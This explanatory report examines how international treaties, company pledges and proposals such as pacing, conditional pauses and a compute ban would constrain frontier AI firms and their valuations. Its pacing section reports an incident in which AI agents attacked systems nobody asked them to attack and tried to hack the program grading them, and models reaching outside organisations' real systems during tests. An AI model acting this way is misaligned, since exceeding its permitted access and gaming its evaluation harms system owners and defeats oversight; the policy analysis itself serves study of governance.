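# Innovation freedom and safety limits for private AI firms under international treaties

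## How would an international treaty reach a private AI company?

A treaty on artificial intelligence would be an agreement between states, yet private companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. These companies, called frontier AI firms, train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and investors value several of them at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Governments have begun to discuss international rules for these firms, largely because they worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or act in ways its developers cannot stop.

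As of December 2026, no treaty in force licenses or caps frontier AI. There is one general convention on AI and human rights, along with a growing number of declarations, company pledges and plans. These are easy to confuse because some nonbinding texts have words like "accord" and "commitment" in their titles.

### From a treaty duty to a penalty

Treaties bind the states that join them. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires each party to carry out its treaties in good faith and bars it from using its domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. A private company such as OpenAI could not join an AI treaty and ordinarily could not break one either.

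Suppose a group of states agree that nobody on their territory may train a model above a certain size without permission. After signing the treaty, each state must ratify it, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The step that matters most to a company comes next, when each state passes a national law, called an implementing law, that requires companies to do what the state agreed to in the treaty.

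The American case *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows what can happen when no domestic law implements a treaty. The International Court of Justice had ruled that American courts must reconsider the convictions of a group of Mexican nationals whom the police had not told of their right to consular help. The US Supreme Court agreed that the ruling bound the United States under international law, but it let Texas disregard the ruling because Congress had never turned the duty into domestic law. An AI treaty could likewise bind a country while leaving the companies inside it free to carry on.

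The implementing law would name a regulator to apply it and give that regulator power to demand documents, inspect data centres and issue licences. A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, and it comes with conditions and can be withdrawn. Requiring one would reverse the usual position of a software company, which may build what it likes unless a rule forbids it. A firm that trained a large model without a licence, or broke the conditions of one, would face a fine, an order to stop, or perhaps the prosecution of its managers. The size of the penalty matters because a $10 million fine is small for a firm that expects to earn billions from a model, whereas losing the licence would end the project.

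A treaty regime consists of the treaty and the bodies, inspections and national laws that put it into effect. If a firm breaks the rules, its own government punishes it. If that government fails to act, the other states have a complaint against the government, but normally not against the firm. They can protest, take the dispute to whatever forum the treaty provides, or suspend their own obligations under the treaty.

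European Union regulations apply directly to companies in every member state, without a national law in between. Someone still has to supervise those companies, and the Dutch cabinet put a draft AI Regulation Implementation Act out for online consultation in April 2026 to arrange this, according to Holland High Tech's *Cabinet takes step regarding oversight of European AI rules* (2026). The EU's AI rules are not a treaty with outside powers, but they give a fair idea of how much national legislation and supervision an international rule would need.

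A government doesn't need a treaty to stop a firm. Dutch members of parliament asked State Secretary Aerdts about reports that on 12 June 2026, after a US export-control decision, Anthropic had switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for everyone who was not an American citizen. Aerdts confirmed knowing of the reports. If the reports are right, one country's decision affected the firm's customers worldwide. So governments already have the power to limit frontier AI firms, at least those based in their own countries. A treaty would add a promise by several governments to use that power on the same terms.

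### What a limit takes away from a firm

A safety limit is any rule that restricts what a firm may train, use or release to reduce the risk of serious harm. Many such rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Regulators like compute as a measure because they can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

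A common rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European line. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, so the stricter rules apply. But compute is only a rough proxy for danger. As training methods improve, firms can get the same abilities with less computation, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed line.

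Part of the firm's loss is financial. Investors value a firm by the profits they expect from it, and profits that arrive later are worth less today. Suppose investors expect a model to earn $10 billion a year indefinitely, starting a year from now. If they want a 10 per cent annual return, they would pay $100 billion for that income (10 divided by 0.10). They would pay about $91 billion if a licensing review delayed the release by a year, and nothing if the regulator refused the licence.

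The firm also loses some innovation freedom, which is its power to decide what to research, build and release, and when. Engineers who would have started the larger model this month must wait, train a smaller one, or work on whatever the regulator wants to see first. Both losses arise because a firm's value depends partly on its ability to choose its next project and act before its rivals do.

The loss of freedom and the loss of value need not be equal, however. A ban on research that nobody expected to make money from would take away a good deal of freedom but hardly any value, while an expensive yearly audit would do roughly the reverse.

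### What exists in December 2026

The main texts and meetings are at very different distances from the chain of ratification, law, regulator and penalty.

| Text or meeting | Date | Who is behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Opened for signature 5 September 2024 | States and the EU | Law, but only for states that ratify, and only once it takes effect |
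| US Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | US president | Law for federal agencies, voluntary for firms |
| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21–22 September 2026 | Leaders and ministers of 21 countries, European Commission | Proposal |
| UN Security Council meeting on AI | 23 September 2026 | Convened by France | Discussion |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | 29 September 2026 | Six US companies, with the White House | Pledge |
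| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies | Pledge |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for 2027 | UK government | Proposal |

The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty about AI that creates legal duties. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Norway and the EU were among the first-day signatories, and Canada and Japan signed in early 2025. Signatories must ratify the convention separately, and it takes effect about three months after five have done so, including at least three members of the Council. By the middle of 2025, none had ratified it.

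More ratifications would have a limited effect on frontier AI firms. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private companies, each state must "address" the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and it may either apply the convention's principles to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". Two states that ratify the convention could therefore treat the same company quite differently. The convention also excludes national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use, the stage when a limit on training would have to apply. States must consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but they need not impose one, and the convention sets no licensing requirement or compute threshold.

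The September call is more ambitious but has no legal force. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September. A 21st country had joined by the next day. The leaders want companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

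In their first request, the leaders ask companies to make testing mandatory, but a company can always drop a requirement it sets for itself. Only an implementing law could make testing mandatory, and the signatories do not promise to pass one.

The bigger difficulty is that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first report of a UN scientific panel, which attributes roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and 15 per cent to China. On those figures, even strict laws in the signatory countries would govern at most a tenth of that computing power within their borders.

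France convened the UN Security Council on 23 September for its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke by video and asked states to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also repeated an earlier call for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. By then Anthropic had reported four cases that summer in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during tests.

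In principle, the UN Security Council offers a quicker route than a treaty, because its binding decisions oblige every UN member without ratification. It has already used this power to make states legislate. Resolution 1540 (2004) requires all of them to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. But a briefing to the Council does not bind states, and the United States and China can each veto a resolution.

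American consent looks unlikely for now. At an earlier Council debate, in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. US policy since then has been consistent with that position. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and, as Tanner and colleagues point out, it expressly rules out any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would go further, but none has passed. The United States does sign international texts on AI when it agrees with their aims. In June it joined 34 other countries in a statement favouring a "pro-growth" approach.

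China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which its officials present as a platform for cooperation on innovation. At a conference in Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. The agreement is a commitment between states, and Tanner and colleagues describe nothing in it that would restrict a company. The only forum that includes every country is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva that same month. According to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU's representative, Roberto Viola, warned there against a "race to the bottom" and offered to share the EU's experience of regulating AI. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

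Britain hopes to find a way between these camps. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office published a speech by Andy Burnham, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which proposes a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The plan's best feature is probably that the G20 includes both the United States and China. It is still undecided whether the compact would be a treaty or another declaration. A few weeks earlier, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain had also agreed with Norway to work together on international governance, among other things.

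### Promises by the companies themselves

AI companies made two pledges directly, rather than through their governments. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the Paris Call on 9 November. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it alongside ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French firm Mistral. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but that the signatories set no shared limits on risk and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks effective enforcement. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion but did not sign.

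The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), also published as the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), is based on shared responsibility, on the grounds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That is surely true, but it leaves open who is accountable for a failure.

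The other pledge is American. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, after a roundtable with President Trump on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. Of the six, only OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris Call.

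The September text had no dates. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. SpaceX now appears among the companies in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The controls are partly meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House wording that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

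These commitments are more concrete than anything in the Paris Call, and readers will be able to check in February whether the companies kept them. They are still weak in places. The companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each firm also hires its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards.

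Commentators on the pledge disagree mostly about whether self-regulation is a flaw. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) criticises the lack of enforcement in its title, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, largely because it relies on self-regulation, but found that it left other questions unanswered. Days before the signing, experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and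 OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). They may well be right, though a company can want to shape the rules and still mean what it promises.

Pledges appeal to firms because each firm decides what counts as keeping its pledge, and so gives up little innovation freedom. A pledge may still have some legal effect. American consumer law forbids deceptive business practices, so a firm that publicly promised an audit and never commissioned one might face a claim, though a firm that commissioned a weak audit probably would not.

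## What limits on AI firms have been proposed, and how strict are they?

Under the companies' pledges, each firm judges its own compliance. Researchers, advocacy groups and the head of one frontier AI firm have proposed limits under which outsiders would judge compliance, and these vary in strictness. The mildest would only require a firm to report what it is doing. Others would require it to pass tests before releasing a model, slow its progress, pause training when a model looks dangerous, or keep training below a set scale. None of these proposals is law, although Anthropic has unilaterally adopted parts of the plan to slow progress.

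Applying each proposed limit to the same training run makes them easier to compare. Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to start training a model on 1 March 2027. The model will have 500 billion parameters and learn from 40 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, twelve times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Larkfield owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and will use 40,000 of them. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would finish in about 88 days, on 28 May.

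### Disclosure

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require frontier developers to send the US government a confidential report each quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research. They would have four business days to report any material change. ARI chose this subject because it considers automated research the capability most likely to make AI development move faster than any fixed schedule for reviewing safety standards.

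Larkfield would start the run on 1 March as planned. Officials would know more about it than they do now, but the filing wouldn't give them the power to stop it, and Larkfield would still make every decision. The duty to file would presumably last as long as the firm stayed at the frontier.

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that firms disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a firm uses 64 per cent of its computing power to make models more capable, 19 per cent to serve customers and 4 per cent for other research, including safety. Disclosure would mostly be groundwork for limits, since a government can't limit a firm's capabilities research until it knows how much there is.

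### Testing before release

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors who work inside a firm with access close to an employee's), a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details. A firm would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test the model. If the risk were unacceptable, the government could block the model's training, internal use or release.

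Larkfield would therefore have to submit a risk assessment around 1 March and the finished model in June. Once the model passed, the firm could sell it, but would have to repeat the process for the next one.

Nobody can yet test a model well enough to declare it safe. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not be used to certify a system. Small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's score, and testers can't anticipate every way a model might do harm. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

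How strict a testing law is depends a good deal on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast the researcher Luca Righetti, who wants tests clear enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who think developers should have to show that it is safe. If Larkfield's results in June are ambiguous, the company could sell its model under a law that required the government to prove danger, but could not sell it, perhaps for years, under one that required Larkfield to prove safety. A testing law that put the burden on developers might therefore be stricter than some proposals for a pause.

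### Pacing

Pacing limits apply to the speed of AI development as well as to individual models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers ideas for US rules. It came out a week after an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI firms asked the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because models are helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries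 that within six to twelve months a similar, more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each firm accepts embedded evaluators. Second, firms in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. At that point Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The November essay added further commitments, though the new waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

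| Subject | What Anthropic has committed to | What Amodei wants for all frontier firms |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Has begun working with them | A legal duty to admit them |
| Wait before a new model may help improve future ones | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend it |
| Pace of training | A delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, from November to January | A block on models that reach certain capability levels before safety has caught up |
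| Outside power to stop a model | Only a law could create this | A government power, with a defined procedure |

The waiting period is an unusual limit because it applies to only one use of a model. Larkfield's new model would be ready on 28 May. Under the law Amodei describes, the firm could not use it to improve later models until between 27 July and 26 August, depending on the length of the wait. In the meantime, the firm could sell the model to customers if it passed the tests, and its engineers could keep using the previous model. Under Anthropic's voluntary version, the engineers could start using the new model on 11 June.

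Larsen and Dean's plan would restrict Larkfield more. They propose capping capabilities research at a fixed share of a firm's computing power, and estimate the effect of a 15 per cent cap from January 2027. Even if Larkfield stopped all its other capabilities research, it would have 15,000 chips for its training run instead of 40,000, and the run would take about 234 days, ending in late October. The other 85,000 chips could serve customers or do safety research. Larsen and Dean think the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid burst of AI improving AI, by roughly a year. They think this is probably too short to prevent a disaster, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

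By comparison, the delays in Amodei's plan look modest. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every improvement from January 2027. This would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay in pretraining would delay them by only two or three days, because the firm's other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. These figures are medians from a very uncertain forecast and probably indicate little more than the order of magnitude.

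Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei offers to slow to 85 when the driver ought to stop. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more concerned with who sets the pace. Amodei likens embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks, but those supervisors have influence because the government can penalise banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. This is a fair objection to a voluntary promise, but it has less force against the law Amodei proposed in November, which would let the government block a model without the firm's agreement.

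That law needs political support, which was scarce in September. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within hours to match the commitment on evaluators, but President Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China and called the premise a "sick conspiracy".

### A conditional pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require governments to stop a training run if it looked too dangerous. It would apply to every civilian or military model above a compute threshold, which would be set by a network of national AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models. The earlier treaty proposals they reviewed would start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Larkfield's run is above all of these thresholds, and one of the proposals, by Tolga Bilge, would ban it.

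Under the conditional treaty, Larkfield could begin in March, but under outside supervision. Accredited private auditors would examine its security, risk management and safety culture. If it rented its chips, the cloud provider would have to report how much computing power it used. A safety institute would test the model during training, at intervals the institute had approved, and would have access to the model's inner workings. Larkfield might also have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risks stay below a set level.

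If the institute concluded in mid-April that the half-trained model posed an unacceptable risk, the US government would have to make Larkfield pause. The proposal sets no time limit on a pause, which would presumably last until the institute changed its mind. The pause could mean three weeks of repairs or the end of the project. At 2025 prices, the 40,000 chips cost about $1.25 billion, though Larkfield could use them to serve customers during the pause.

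The scheme is appealing because a firm with a safe model loses little beyond the cost of the audits. Its weakness is that the institutes would have to decide what is "unacceptable" using tests that can't certify that a model is safe. The institutes would also have to trust each other, because each might get deep access only to models built in its own country. China would then have to accept an American verdict on Larkfield, and the United States a Chinese verdict on Larkfield's rivals. Scholefield and colleagues recognise that the treaty would be effective only if both countries joined.

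### A ban above a set scale

The strictest proposal covered here comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that believes superintelligent AI built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban all training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

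Larkfield's plan is 120 times over the limit. On its 40,000 chips, a training run would reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about seventeen and a half hours. Some openly available models from 2025 also exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. They chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

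At most, Larkfield could train, for example, a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which would take 9 × 10^23 operations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related but separate text, shows how approval might work. The US government would report the run in advance to a new international agency and provide all the training code and supervised access to the data. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, Larkfield could go ahead, but the agency could extend the review as often as it liked. It could also demand copies of the model during training and order a pause.

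Under that draft, Larkfield couldn't get around the ban by improving a model it already had. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty would count as post-training, which has a lower cap of 10^23 operations. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would also have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, including Larkfield's, into monitored facilities. Larkfield could keep running its existing models there for customers.

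MIRI's agreement also restricts research. Better algorithms would gradually weaken a limit on scale alone, so Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This restricts innovation more than the training ban does, because a Larkfield engineer might break the law by pursuing an idea on one laptop.

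The two MIRI-related texts differ on who would make decisions. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of the United States and China and admit other powerful states later. The annotated draft would create a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, which would decide most matters by majority vote. Under this draft, the agency's director-general could change a training limit immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days without the council's approval, so a run that a firm had planned for months could become illegal overnight. The council could also exempt activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles by a two-thirds vote.

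The ban would last until superintelligence could be built safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. They admit that it would give up useful AI capabilities, cost industry and financial markets money, surrender the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Since they don't expect governments to accept all this soon, they include stages leading from present conditions to the full agreement. The annotated draft, however, advises against building the capacity to halt AI research but waiting to use it, on the grounds that the danger is already clear enough.

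### Would governments agree to any of this?

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The usual reply is that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but that depends on how dangerous the race is.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a country, restraint by both is worth 60 to each, and a loss of control over AI would cost each of them 1,000. If China holds back and the United States races, with a probability p of disaster, the United States can expect

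100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 100 − 1,100p

This is less than 60 once p is above about 3.6 per cent, so restraint can be the better choice even without goodwill between the two countries. But if p is 5 per cent and China races anyway, the United States would gain nothing by holding back and still face the danger, for an expected loss of 50. If it had an even chance of winning, it would do better to race too, as long as that did not raise the danger above about 9.5 per cent. On these numbers, each country wants to hold back only if it is confident that the other is doing so.

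Verification therefore matters a great deal, and it is central to the companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue there that rules can constrain how firms develop and deploy frontier models in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Such rules would cover more of a firm's work than testing before release does. They would apply to Larkfield from March, while the firm was still training, as well as in June.

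McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, reject this whole approach. They believe safety depends on the United States staying ahead, because authoritarian countries will sign agreements, break them when convenient, and catch up while American firms obey. They also doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" means, and worry that limits on models would become limits on speech. Checking compliance would require access to models, data and private code, which they think firms and governments would refuse to give. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which need scarce materials that inspectors can track, while AI training is quickly becoming cheaper.

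Anthropic now gives outside evaluators the kind of access that McBride and Thierer thought highly unlikely, and OpenAI has promised to do so. Giving that access to a Chinese inspector would still be a big step beyond giving it to an American evaluator. The materials are also harder to get than McBride and Thierer suggest. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that a shortage of computing power, due partly to US export controls on chips, holds back Chinese AI firms. If export controls can limit who gets the chips, a treaty could probably keep track of many of them. McBride and Thierer's point about algorithms is stronger, since cheaper training makes any fixed threshold harder to enforce.

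Their main argument is about leadership, but leading doesn't make American models safe, and the incident that alarmed Amodei involved an American company. The United States would still take a risk by stopping alone, because its lead is short. Brookings puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones, and Scher and colleagues think a Chinese firm might catch up about six months into a lone American pause.

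### How long would a slowdown have to last?

Amodei shares part of McBride and Thierer's position. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI, and in his November essay Amodei calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he thinks firms can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this.

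He does think that one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk, because today's models can teach researchers much about the dangers of capable AI. Models were too weak for this in 2023, when others first called for a pause.

Lifland replies that it would take many years. He doubts that researchers will know how to make superintelligent AI safe within a year or two, even with AI helping them. He wants a slowdown much longer than the American lead, so he concludes that it probably requires an international deal. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

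The two men disagree mostly about how hard the safety research is, and neither can measure that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. Lifland's "many years" is also partly unsupported, because his forecasts estimate how long various rules would delay AI and provide little evidence of how long researchers need. Still, slowing down for too long is easier to correct than ending a slowdown too early. A government can speed up again later, provided that its rivals have slowed down too, but it may not get a second chance if it speeds up too soon.

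The condition about rivals is the strongest point on Amodei's side. Lifland and colleagues answer it in part by arguing that Chinese firms learn from American models and steal American methods, so a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well. Chinese development would still continue. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. This is a problem for both Amodei, who wants China to coordinate on safety while the United States keeps its lead and its export controls, and Lifland, whose plan depends on a deal. If China proved determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing.

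## What do safety limits do to the value of an AI firm?

Larkfield could start its training run on schedule or have to wait decades, depending on the limit governments chose. Its shareholders would care about the delay mainly because it would affect the returns they expect from the firm, and some limits could increase those returns.

### Valuing a firm that grows

A firm's valuation is the sum of its future cash flows, each discounted, or marked down for arriving later. A year's cash flow is the money left after the firm has paid its costs, including chips and data centres. If CF is the cash flow expected over the coming year, r the yearly return investors require and g the yearly growth in cash flow, the value is

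V = CF/(1 + r) + CF(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + CF(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = CF/(r − g)

The formula only works if r is larger than g. Suppose investors require a 12 per cent return, and expect $20 billion from Larkfield next year and 10 per cent annual growth after that. The firm is worth 20/(0.12 − 0.10), or $1,000 billion.

If a safety limit slows growth to 9 per cent, the value falls by a third to 20/0.03, about $667 billion, although next year's cash flow is the same. If slower development also saves $5 billion a year in computing costs, the value is 25/0.03, about $833 billion. This assumes that the saving also grows by 9 per cent a year. A flat $5 billion a year would add only about $42 billion.

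One percentage point of growth changes the firm's value so much because most of that value comes from profits far in the future. At 10 per cent growth, only about a sixth of Larkfield's $1,000 billion comes from its first ten years. No firm can grow at 10 per cent forever, since it would eventually outgrow the world economy, so analysts usually forecast fast growth for some years and slower growth after that. The formula assumes constant growth, so it exaggerates the effect of a one-point change, though probably less for a frontier AI firm than for a supermarket chain.

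### Other ways a limit changes the value

Growth and spending are only two of the channels. The invented cases below each start from the $1,000 billion firm and change one thing.

| Channel | What happens to Larkfield | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Every cash flow arrives a year late | $893 billion |
| A temporary halt to growth | No growth for two years, then 10 per cent again | $831 billion |
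| Compliance cost | Audits and paperwork cost $200 million a year, rising with the firm | $990 billion |
| Protection from rivals | Licensing keeps competitors out, and cash flow is 10 per cent higher | $1,100 billion |

Two years without growth cost Larkfield $169 billion, about half of what it loses from growing one percentage point more slowly forever. Shareholders should therefore care a good deal about whether a slowdown has a credible end date. The one or two extra years that Amodei wants would be much cheaper for them than MIRI's ban, which might last decades. Audit costs hardly matter to a firm this size, though they could keep a small one out of the business.

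The $1,000 billion also assumes that nothing ever ruins the firm. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident or lawsuit that leaves shareholders with nothing. Larkfield is then worth

20 × 0.99 / (1.12 − 1.10 × 0.99) ≈ $639 billion

A limit that removed this danger but lowered growth by one percentage point would raise the value to $667 billion, so shareholders would be slightly better off. Nobody knows the true probability of the danger. Shareholders also have a reason to worry too little about it, because they can't lose more than they invested, however much damage the firm does to other people.

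Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists several ways the risk of an accident affects investors: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and reduced trust among business customers. Safety limits cause some of these problems and help prevent others.

The effect on a firm's value also depends on whether its rivals face the same limits. If Larkfield slowed down alone, customers would move to its rivals, and its growth might fall to 8 per cent, which would halve its value to $500 billion. A treaty that imposed the same restraint on every firm would cost Larkfield less, which is probably the best commercial argument for an international rule.

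### The trading day of 14 September 2026

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on Saturday 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX expressed agreement over the weekend. Investors had an early chance to react to the idea of a slowdown when stock markets opened on Monday.

*Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) gives prices from about 11:30 a.m. in New York. The closing figures below come from *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026), *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (CBS News, 2026) and *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026).

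| Share or index | Change | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | almost +2% | Late morning |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Late morning |
| Meta | about +1.4% | Late morning |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | Close |
| AMD | −4% | Close |
| Micron | −5.3% | Close |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.6% | Close |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | Close |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −0.3% | Close |

AMD was down between 5 and 6 per cent in the morning and later recovered part of that. The chipmaker Marvell started with a similar loss and, according to the German magazine BÖRSE ONLINE, ended at least 7 per cent down. The Nasdaq was down 1.3 per cent early on but recovered more than half of that.

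Alphabet and Meta probably held their gains until the close. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that communication services, the sector that includes both companies, closed up 2.79 per cent, while the technology sector, which includes Nvidia and Microsoft, fell 1.67 per cent.

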